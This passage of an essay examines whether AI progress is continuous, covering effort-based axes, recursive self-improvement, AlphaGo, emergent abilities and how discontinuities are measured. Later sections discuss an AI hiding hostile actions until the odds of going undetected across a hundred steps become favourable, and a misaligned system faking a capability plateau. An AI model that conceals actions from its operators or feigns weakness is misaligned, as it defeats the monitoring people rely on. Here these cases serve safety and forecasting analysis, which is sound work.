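On a graph against the date, everything depends on I. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA, where c stands for the stock of computers. AI labour is now both the output of the process and its input. Substituting this into the equation gives

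dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and A becomes infinite in finite time.

For example, if β = 0.5, λ = θ = c = 1, and A starts at 1, the effort equation becomes A = (1 + S/2)². If people supply a constant effort of 1, S equals the elapsed time, t. If AI does the research, A = 1/(1 − t/2)².

| Software efficiency A | Accumulated effort S | Time if effort stays at 1 | Time if AI does the research |
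|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 18 | 18 | 1.8 |

The first two columns are the same in both cases, so plotting A against S gives an ordinary quadratic with nothing unusual in it. Plotting the AI case against time, with one reading per unit, gives 1, then 4, and then no finite value, because A becomes infinite at time 2. The curve has no jumps before then, but readings at fixed dates would miss nearly all of the growth.

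If AI takes over research from people, people will probably do most of the work at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why a graph of progress against calendar time might then bend sharply. Global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. As long as AI's share is tiny, its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate, even if nothing unusual happened to the AI systems that year.

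Yudkowsky also thinks effort is the better axis for understanding causes. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that this pace should depend on the engineers, not on calendar time. If the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, as in hyperbolic growth, though each would still seem to the engineers to take 18 months.

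He doesn't believe those figures as a forecast, and he raises the obvious objection himself. Anyone can count transistors per year, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the "knowledge" of chip designers. Calendar time has a real advantage here because the data already include dates, while effort has to be estimated.

Shah and colleagues therefore agree with much of what Yudkowsky says about feedback. They accept that an AI that improves its own successors could drastically speed up progress over calendar time, and deny only that progress would jump relative to the inputs to AI development.

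However, the model can't show that they are right, because its equation is smooth and so must produce a smooth curve against effort. It also describes efficiency, while their assumption is about general capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as research output per unit of computation on the tasks it has automated. A rise in efficiency is like hiring more of the same researchers, while a rise in capability lets AI do tasks that no number of the earlier systems could have done. If one small change made many such tasks possible at once, capability would jump, and an equation with only A in it can't represent that jump.

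### How strong the feedback is

Runaway growth in A requires the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, to be above 1. In the example above, it is 2. The best-known estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which used data on the chess program Stockfish and found a ratio of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the chess data do not rule out runaway growth. In other kinds of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but not significantly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 from the same research.

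*Estimating Idea Production* warns against relying on any of these. Effort and progress can be correlated without effort causing progress, for instance if programmers join a project because it is going well. The chess study had no way to correct for this. The simplest method, dividing one growth rate by the other, probably overstates the returns in chess by a good deal.

Handing the research to AI could cause a dramatic change of pace on the date graph even if the ratio is below 1. With λ = 1 and β = 1.2, the ratio is 0.83, so A never becomes infinite and its percentage growth slows as it rises. But A still reaches 100 at about time 7.6 if AI does the research, compared with about time 208 at a constant effort of 1. The threshold of 1 determines only whether growth keeps accelerating by itself.

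A more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), uses data from AI companies. It measures the returns to research effort by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort, assuming that both grow steadily. The estimates it collects of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for the main stage of training at small scale, through 2.5-fold for that stage at the largest scale, to tenfold for the whole process. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries are a third of research spending and computation is the rest, effort grows about threefold a year. The returns are then about 0.4 on the lowest efficiency estimate, 0.8 on the 2.5-fold estimate and 2 on the highest, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

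High returns would not be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Research effort also has to rise when AI gets better, and AI has to get better when its software becomes more efficient. Writing I = cA assumes both. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, and tentatively calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the current gain at about 9 percent and rising, so they don't think AI has crossed the threshold, but they can't rule out that it will soon.

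Research also needs computers to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if thinking and computation can't replace each other, large numbers of AIs doing research will soon be waiting for the same machines, and the intelligence explosion will die out. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive.

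"Inputs" can mean several things, and which ones are counted affects the shape of the graph as well as the forecast. If experiments are the bottleneck, progress plotted against AI labour alone will flatten, even if nothing is wrong with the AI. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* points out that once a system starts improving itself, its power could rise sharply while the supply of computation stays the same. Progress would then look continuous when plotted against dates but discontinuous when plotted against computation.

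Another choice is to count rounds of improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that AI improves its successors in steps and calls the length of a step the generation time. If steps have a minimum length, only a finite number fit before any date, so A can't become infinite however much each step adds. In the example above, if a new system could replace the old one only every half unit of time, A would be about 2.4 at time 1 instead of 4, and about 8.8 at time 2 instead of infinite. It would still grow faster than any exponential, because each new system would multiply A by more than the last one did.

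Counting rounds also shows how much AI improves with each release, which neither the date nor total effort does. Two developers might have the same curve against time, with one releasing a slightly better system every week and the other a much better one every year. The first would give testers many intermediate systems but little time with each, while the second would give them plenty of time but perhaps no system of intermediate strength to test. Ord lists larger jumps per release among the dangers because they take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

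### AlphaGo on different axes

AlphaGo is the case people cite most often, and the size of its jump depends heavily on what progress is plotted against. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another conversation from September 2021, Christiano first plotted it against the date. Go programs improved by about one stone a year (a stone is the unit of handicap in Go) from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 they played like strong amateurs. The first published version of AlphaGo came about four years later and was four or five stones better, almost exactly on the trend. Its successor, AlphaZero, departed far from the trend by gaining about another eight stones, which Christiano put at five or six years ahead of schedule.

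Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in stones. The obvious measure was Elo, a rating based on who beats whom, and he worried that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight to make the result seem predictable. To him, going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that the trend graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he had meant a fixed Elo difference anyway. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, he got a larger jump. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After some corrections he settled on about ten years ahead, and he agreed that this was much more than five.

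Computation accounts for part of the lead. Christiano attributes about three of the seven to ten stones of AlphaZero's lead to greater computation (Christiano and colleagues). In the Elo version, at least two of the 11 years come from the hardware used during play. Plotting progress against computation therefore brings AlphaGo and AlphaZero closer to the trend, but most of the jump remains.

Engineering effort may explain much of the rest. Christiano says that very little money had gone into Go before, and that even the AlphaGo prototype took far more engineering than any earlier program. This is plausible, but he has no figures for how many hours DeepMind or its predecessors spent, so nobody in the conversation could plot Go progress against effort.

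Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggests another axis in *Continuity Assumptions*. He distinguishes continuity in real time from continuity in learning time, and says AlphaGo and AlphaZero look much less like a jump when "learning effort spent" replaces the date. Learning time here refers to the learning done by the system being trained. A program that learns by playing against itself can play more games in a day than a person could in a lifetime, so a player who checks on it once a week sees a leap, while a graph of its strength against games played might rise steadily. Kulveit doesn't supply such a graph either.

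Christiano concluded that the burst of investment makes AlphaGo a poor guide to a field where investment is already enormous. Yudkowsky disagreed and repeated his complaint about smooth curves found in hindsight.

Christiano is probably right about the cause, but his explanation would not have helped a Go player in 2014 very much. To predict the jump from a graph of progress against effort, the player would have had to foresee that DeepMind would spend far more on Go than anyone had before. Outsiders can see spending on general AI more easily, but they may not find it any easier to see how much research AI systems do inside a company.

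### Whether the assumption can fail

Counting AI labour as an input seems to make approximate continuity very hard to refute. Suppose AI progress became a hundred times faster next year. A defender could say that research effort, now mostly done by machines, had also grown a hundredfold, so there had been no discontinuity. If the same answer works for every acceleration, we can't use the assumption to predict how fast AI will progress.

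But it still rules out a jump at fixed effort. If A leapt from 4 to 16 in the example above while S stayed at 2, the effort graph would have a vertical step. Counting the new system's labour would not remove the step, because that labour starts adding to S only after the leap. Shah and colleagues also count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump.

A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* describes such a case, without claiming it is realistic. Someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run. In the first 24 hours the system goes from random behaviour to the level of a preschooler, and in the next 24 it becomes superintelligent. Progress is continuous in the system's learning time, since it passes through every level in between. But progress would look almost vertical if plotted against all the computation and research the field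 had ever put into AI, because two days of training would add very little to that total. Someone who says that progress is "continuous in effort" therefore has to specify whether they mean the effort spent training one system or the effort of the whole field.

Anyone who plots progress against effort also has to say how much effort an AI system's work represents. They could count the computation it uses, or the hours a person would need for the same tasks. If they instead infer the effort from how much progress the AI made, the graph will be smooth by definition, and the assumption that progress is smooth relative to effort will be empty. The formula I = cA partly does this, because under it better software counts as more labour.

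There is currently no standard way to measure research effort when AI does part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says that the field has no agreed yardstick of AI research automation. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending, but they found no data on how much computation companies use to run AI systems as researchers. Another option is to adjust total research spending for price changes, but no existing price index fits, because computation gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't. Outsiders therefore can't test approximate continuity properly once AI does much of the research. A company with the data could choose a conversion that made its own forecast look accurate, unless it had published its conversion beforehand.

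### What it offers people who live by the calendar

Running experiments and thinking about the results takes time. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, the podcast host Filan asked Albanie, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, how a laboratory could learn by trial and error if capabilities improved smoothly with research effort but extremely fast in calendar time. Albanie answered that the laboratory would keep measuring its models' research ability and keep a safety margin ahead of the next stage, checking more often as progress sped up. If a check could not establish that continuing was safe, the system would have to stop.

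The example above shows roughly how quickly the checks would bunch up. Suppose one unit of time is a year and the laboratory runs a full safety evaluation each time A doubles. The first doubling takes about seven months, the fourth about eleven weeks and the seventh less than four weeks. An evaluation that takes two months fits into each of the first four intervals but not the fifth. The laboratory's position looks excellent when plotted against effort, with a check at every doubling and no surprises between them, but in calendar time it has to stop or skip a check after about a year and a half.

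AI could do much of the evaluation too, and Albanie agreed with Filan that the plan would have to rely on this if progress were fast. If safety work sped up as much as the rest, an evaluation that took two months at the start would take about four days by the time A reached 16. But this works only for tasks that consist of thinking, and only if people can trust the AI that does them. A laboratory can't speed up a month of observing what users do with a new model, or make a regulator read faster. Albanie said the difficulty of setting up trustworthy schemes of this kind was one of the most likely reasons for progress to halt.

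Kulveit is more hopeful that a developer could stop in time. In *Continuity Assumptions* he argues that even in the two-day scenario, a developer with fast enough oversight could notice the system nearing human level and end the run, perhaps because people had become more careful after an earlier, smaller disaster. One commenter replied that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Another thought the difference between continuous and discontinuous change stops mattering in practice once the change is faster than people can observe it, decide and act.

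How reassuring this is also depends on who controls the effort. A developer can stop adding effort, so it benefits from knowing that each further bit brings only a little more capability. A parliament, a trade union or a competing laboratory cannot stop the developer's work, so the pace of progress in calendar time matters more to them. Ord warns that faster feedback would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In the example above, a rival following the same path three months later has about three quarters of the leader's efficiency when it starts. At time 1.8 it has about a fifth, though it is still three months behind.

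The possible responses Ord mentions include limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A monthly limit would tie effort back to the calendar, so smooth progress against one would mean smooth progress against the other. But someone would have to measure capability inside the company every month and enforce the limit on a developer whose rivals might not be keeping to it.

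## Choosing the scale and the cutoff

People who agree on which stage to measure and what to plot it against still have to decide how to score the results. The same answers can show a sudden jump under one scoring method and a gradual rise under another.

### When only perfect answers count

Suppose a system has to carry out a ten-step calculation and earns a point only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

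| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Answers with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50 to 80 percent adds only about 11 points to the score on a ten-step task where every step must be right. Raising it from 80 to 99 percent adds about 80. If p is the accuracy per step, the score is p¹⁰ and its slope is 10p⁹, so one more percentage point per step adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 50 percent and about 6 when p is 95 percent. The score starts to rise at a higher accuracy per step when tasks are longer. With a hundred steps, a system with 95 percent accuracy per step gets 0.6 percent of answers completely right. At 99 percent it gets 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it gets 90 percent.

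This curve is steep but has no break. An examiner can add one by setting a pass mark. If a system passes when at least half of its answers are perfect, it fails at 90 percent accuracy per step and passes at 95 percent, so a chart of passes and failures jumps from fail to pass.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly or only seem to because of scoring like this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published scores from several families of models against training computation. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance across several tenfold increases in computation and then rose far above it.

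One task was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion. Another task was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

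Results on a test called Word in Context show why this worried people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training computation, later did better than guessing. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-3's failure that models of this design couldn't do the task would have been wrong.

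Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, scored the same model answers in two ways. The answers came from four models in the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which were asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exactly correct answers, the ability seemed to appear abruptly for answers four or five digits long. They also scored the answers by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the right one. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

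They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models got more answers exactly right than chance would explain. A short test can miss a small ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a hundred-question test about nine times out of ten, and so appear unable to do the task at all.

For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 percent goes from zero points to one. Its Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only improves from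 0.26 to 0.24. When they looked at LaMDA's Brier scores on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than the re-scoring. If most tasks use those two scores, most reported jumps would appear on tasks that use them even if the scoring caused none. But the paper also describes jumps produced on purpose. Networks of different sizes learned to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the score counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

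Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, saying that some reported abilities appear to be mirages but that language models may still have genuinely emergent ones.

Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation. For six BIG-Bench tasks they measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns the right answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat, which supports Schaeffer's argument. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the slope of the loss curve also changed at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. The jumps also remained when they used scores that give partial credit on three tasks.

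Schaeffer and colleagues have a good explanation of why scores that give partial credit can still jump. BLEU, one of these scores, multiplies together the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. Their simulations show that a small change in the error rate can produce a large change in BLEU. The bend in the loss curve is harder to explain this way, because the loss has no cutoff.

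### Abrupt changes on continuous measures

Later research has found sharp changes even when the scoring has no cutoff. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what happens inside neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It cites work from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal workings.

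In an older example, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that detect repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head helps the model predict that C comes next. To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they subtracted its loss at the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly while the induction heads were forming, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss curve had only a small bump. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a period of that length would have been less than one percent of its training.

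Studies of individual predictions give similar results. Chang and colleagues (2024) followed the loss on a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points in different runs, so these changes were probably not noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed together and found concepts that models learned abruptly, with no visible change in the overall loss curve at the time.

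These experiments follow one model through its training, while Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models of different sizes. An ability that appears suddenly halfway through training may already have been present in the developer's previous model. The experiments show that abrupt learning isn't always an effect of scoring, but we can't use them to predict how large the steps between releases will be.

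*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. A slightly shallower model therefore lacks an ability that a deeper one can have, under any scoring method. This is a clear counterexample to the view that all such thresholds are created by the choice of scoring method, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary tasks have a minimum depth.

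A jump on a continuous measure may also come from a gradual change inside the network. In grokking, a network learns its training examples early but keeps failing on new ones, sometimes for a long time, until its loss on new examples drops sharply. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks that had grokked modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face) and found that a general method for solving the problems had been developing gradually during the plateau, before the test results changed. But they identified the internal quantity to track by studying the finished network, so someone watching during training would not have known what to look for. Grokking also happens almost only in narrow settings like this one.

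### How an average can hide a jump

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 separate skills, and each skill jumps from 0 to 100 percent at a different model size. The average score then rises one point at a time, which looks like steady improvement on a graph, although no skill improved steadily.

Something like this may happen in real models. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues (2023), the quantisation model, in which a network learns many small units of ability and may learn each one suddenly. Units that matter for common text affect the loss more than units that matter for rare text, and their effects add up to a smooth curve. We should therefore expect the familiar smooth fall in loss as models grow whether models learn every skill gradually or learn each one abruptly at different times.

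Averaging also explains why cutoffs don't always produce visible jumps. The answer to a multiple-choice question changes from wrong to right at a definite point, but on a test with a thousand questions of varying difficulty, the answers change at different points and the total score rises gradually. A jump becomes visible when the questions are so similar that the answers all change together, as with addition problems of the same length.

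A smooth average score is good evidence against sudden improvement at everything, which is what DeepMind's continuity assumption is mainly about. If 40 of the 100 skills had gone from 0 to 100 percent in the same model, the average would have risen by 40 points at once. But the average is poor evidence about any one skill, because the same rise in a single skill would add only one point. A laboratory worried that its model will learn to break into computer networks therefore needs a graph of that skill.

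### Gaps between models and DeepMind's review

A smooth curve can look like a jump if few models lie along it. Suppose a model's loss per step halves whenever its training computation grows tenfold. Four models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, might get 2, 14, 37 and 61 percent of answers completely right on a ten-step task. If the developer had trained only the first and third, the published results would be 2 and 37 percent, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

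Some of the gaps in the 2022 data were almost that large. In DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which Wei and colleagues list, the largest model used about 66 times the training computation of the next largest. In DeepMind's Gopher family, the ratio was about 43. Both families' MMLU scores jumped across these gaps. The size at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

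In their 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues reviewed studies of how well people can predict scores from smaller models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) returned to abilities that Wei's group had called emergent and found that they could predict them accurately with a different method. Three results concern broad scores:

- Owen (2024) extrapolated total scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU to models with ten times the computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.
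- Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation of the model they were predicting.
- Ruan and colleagues took scores on eight benchmarks and calculated the weighted mix that best explains the differences between models. This mix rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation.

Scores on single tasks were often much harder to predict. But on most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 percent. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a task that people had chosen to trip up language models. Each of these leaps came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation, though the GPT-4 figure is an estimate.

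The review supports a fairly modest conclusion. An error of 20 points is large on an exam where guessing earns 25 percent. The weighted mix in Ruan's study is a kind of average, so it could be smooth even if individual skills were not. Most of these studies also changed only model size and kept the prompts and tools the same, while a developer can change all three at once.

The 90 percent cutoff suits some dangers better than others. If a system succeeds with probability q on each of k independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. An attacker whose program breaks into a computer one time in ten therefore has an 88 percent chance of getting in within twenty attempts. For that attacker, a rise in the success rate per attempt from 0 to 10 percent may matter more than a rise from 10 to 90. The 90 percent cutoff is more reasonable for plans that allow only one attempt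 because a failure would alert everyone.

### Cutoffs that belong to the world

Researchers have chosen most of the cutoffs so far, and they could use smoother measures instead. The best objection to doing so is that people often need a result that passes the cutoff. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a yes-or-no score and gradually on a finer one. For many purposes the yes-or-no score is the relevant one. A proof with one false step doesn't prove the theorem. A program that has to run overnight without supervision is useless if it crashes at the last of ten steps, even though the first nine worked. Scoring it by the share of correct steps would give a smoother graph, but it wouldn't measure whether the program does what its owner needs.

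Yudkowsky's example of an AI that conceals its actions is a stronger case, because the system responds to the cutoff. Suppose it has to take a hundred actions unnoticed. If operators have a 95 percent chance of missing each one, the whole plan has a 0.6 percent chance of staying hidden. Raising the chance of missing each action to 99.9 percent raises the plan's chance to 90 percent. An AI that understood this would do nothing in the first case and might act in the second, so its operators would not see hostile actions gradually become more common as its skill improved.

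Shah and colleagues, whose safety plan depends on continuity, accept much of the objection. They write that people discussing general AI capabilities often care about the score with the cutoff, and that this score may not be predictable from the smoother one. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smoother measure. Researchers who find a suitable measure only after an ability has appeared may be misled by hindsight. This concern is similar to Yudkowsky's complaint about measuring Go programs in stones.

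Someone who still expects gradual progress can reply that a real cutoff need not be a surprise. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two claims about emergent abilities: that they are sharp, and that nobody can predict when they will appear. A cutoff in the world makes the change sharp, but forecasters who know where it is and have a smooth measure of the underlying skill may still be able to predict roughly when a system will cross it. Barez and colleagues report one such attempt, in which Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a particular task, making the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. The size of this shift let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the computation.

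Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors, though. On a hundred-step task, accuracy of 97, 98 or 99 percent per step gives a score of 5, 13 or 37 percent. A forecaster who misjudges the smooth measure by one point could be wrong about the score by a factor of nearly three.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the steps. A system that always gets the same nine steps right and the tenth wrong has an average accuracy of 90 percent, so the formula predicts that 35 percent of its answers will be perfect, but none are. When it learns the missing step, its average accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent, while its share of perfect answers rises from 0 to 100 percent. Yudkowsky's precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights would behave like this if the machine needed every insight. The gradualist has to argue that developers would notice the failing step and improve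 it gradually. That is plausible when they can see the failure, but less so when they don't know that a step is missing.

Real-world cutoffs are also often softer than they first appear. A mathematician can sometimes repair a flawed proof, and code with two mistakes may still save a programmer an afternoon of work. A system can also soften the cutoff by checking its own work. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, then finds and fixes half of its errors, its per-step accuracy rises to 95 percent and its share of perfect ten-step answers rises from 35 to 60 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no study that measures whether people's judgements of usefulness have thresholds. Without such a study, a researcher who picks a strict cutoff because "that is what users need" is partly guessing.

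### Checking a claimed jump

A report that a new model has made a leap should include a continuous score alongside the thresholded one, the number of questions on the test, and how much more computation the new model had than the previous one. If the continuous score also leaps, the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. If it rises smoothly, the next step is to move the cutoff.

The table shows the share of answers that count as correct under stricter and looser rules for two hypothetical models on ten-step problems. The old model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and the new one 95 percent.

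| Wrong steps allowed | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| One | 74% | 91% | 18 |
| Two | 93% | 99% | 6 |

The gain between the same models shrinks from 25 points to 6 because the old model was already nearly as good as the new one under the loosest rule. A reader therefore needs to know which rule applies to the job. The gain is small if an experienced programmer will check the work and can easily fix two mistakes, but large if the code will control a machine with nobody watching, because the strict rule then applies.

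How a forecaster should treat a cutoff depends partly on who or what imposes it. If a benchmark's designer chose a pass mark of 70 percent because it was a round number, nothing changes in the world when a model's score goes from 69 to 71, and the continuous score is the better guide. The same caution applies to the 50 percent success rate that researchers use when they measure how long a task a model can complete, and to rules that count a historical jump only if it was worth ten or a hundred years of earlier progress. A regulator's limit on errors is different, because hospitals or airlines can't use a system until it meets the limit. The regulator can also change the limit, so a forecaster has to follow the politics as well as the technology. Politics doesn't affect the cutoff set by a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, which rejects any false step.

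The cutoff for concealment depends on both the AI system and the laboratory monitoring it. The more closely a laboratory monitors its systems, the more skill a system needs before it could expect to act unseen.

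## Choosing the earlier trend and sizing the jump

How surprising a result is depends on what people had reason to expect, so once forecasters have chosen a scale, they have to extend an earlier trend to the date of the new result and measure how far the result is from it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has made the most detailed attempt to do this for technology in general. Its staff and contributors spent several years looking for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies.

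### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019:

1. Choose a metric and collect its history. There must be at least two data points before the one in question, because otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.
2. Decide whether the earlier data look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and when the relevant trend began.
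3. Calculate the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that trend.
4. Work out how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, then subtract the years that have passed since the last data point.
5. Call the result a moderate discontinuity if it is more than ten years early, and a large one if it is at least a hundred years early.

Suppose a metric rises from 400 to 600 over a century and reaches 820 five years later. If the earlier trend is linear, the metric was gaining 2 units a year, so the new gain of 220 units equals 110 years of progress at that rate. It took five years, so the result came 105 years early, which makes it a large discontinuity.

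An exponential curve through the same two points grows by about 0.4 percent a year. The time it needs to get from 600 to 820 is

100 × ln(820/600) / ln(600/400) ≈ 77 years

Subtracting five leaves 72, which makes the same result a moderate discontinuity. Any value between 810 and about 918 in that year would be a large discontinuity measured against the straight line and a moderate one measured against the exponential.

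Two points can't show which curve is right, so researchers must use judgement. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear if it doesn't bend upwards, leans towards an exponential in ambiguous cases, and doesn't usually look for other shapes. It keeps expecting the old rate after a metric jumps once, but starts a new, faster trend after two jumps in a row.

They also ask whether the new point is clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend, and call the discontinuity "robust" if it is. On a noisy graph with five data points, a point forty years ahead of the trend may not be surprising. One researcher judged robustness in each case, without a formula.

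### How the choice of trend changes the answer

The trend's starting date can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose the metric in the example stood at 500 after ninety years and gained another 100 units in the last ten. Someone who extends only the last decade's trend expects 10 units a year, so the gain of 220 equals 22 years of progress at that rate, and the new result is 17 years early instead of 105.

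Land speed records show the same problem in real data. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), no record was more than ten years early compared with the average rate across all records. But four records were 12 to 25 years early if one divides the history into several straight trends. The record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived, and by 164 a year afterwards. An improvement of 25 miles per hour equals about 14 years of progress at the slow rate and about eight weeks at the fast one. The clearest change was in the slope, and the number of discontinuities depends on how soon the analyst accepts the new slope as the trend.

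The choice of curve made even more difference for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of 1858. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Compared with an exponential trend in their sizes, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But their sizes also fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 1870, and by that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

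On such a curve, a ship of any size built a dozen years before the curve reaches infinity can be at most a dozen years early. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*, so the hyperbola soon stopped fitting the data. That is a good reason to prefer the exponential, but nobody could have known it in 1858. Anyone who thinks AI is on a hyperbolic path, as Christiano does, has reason to be wary of measuring jumps in years, because even a huge jump near the end of such a path would be only slightly early.

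Measuring in years also makes the size of a jump depend on how fast the field was already moving. At 0.4 percent a year, an improvement of about 4 percent equals ten years of progress. If a metric doubles every year, a new result has to be about a thousand times better than the last to equal ten years. A small improvement in a slow-moving field can therefore count as a discontinuity while a hundredfold improvement in a fast-moving one does not. Giving the ratio between the new result and the old one alongside the number of years would also show readers how large the improvement was.

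### A century of nothing, then a leap

The last step of the calculation subtracts the years that have passed. AI Impacts accepts the odd consequence that a metric has no discontinuity if it makes no progress for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once.

In the example, suppose the metric stays at 600 for a century and then leaps to 800. The leap would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and 100 years have passed, so it is zero years early. But suppose the analyst also included a data point from the ninety-ninth year, when the metric still stood at 600. The average rate since the beginning would then be about 1 unit a year, only one year would have passed since the last point, and the same leap would be 198 years early. Many of these historical series consist only of new records, so a century without one adds no points to the graph.

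Old data are full of gaps, and the rule stops analysts from treating every gap as a discontinuity. If historians have lost a century of records, steady progress will look like a long pause followed by a leap.

It is also reasonable for judging whether long-run progress has sped up, but poor for judging whether people had any warning. Someone whose parents and grandparents saw no progress would not expect a hundred years' worth of it next week, even if it only brought the metric back to an old trend. Likewise, if an AI skill did not improve for several generations of models and then caught up in one release, its users would not expect the jump.

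### One invention, many metrics

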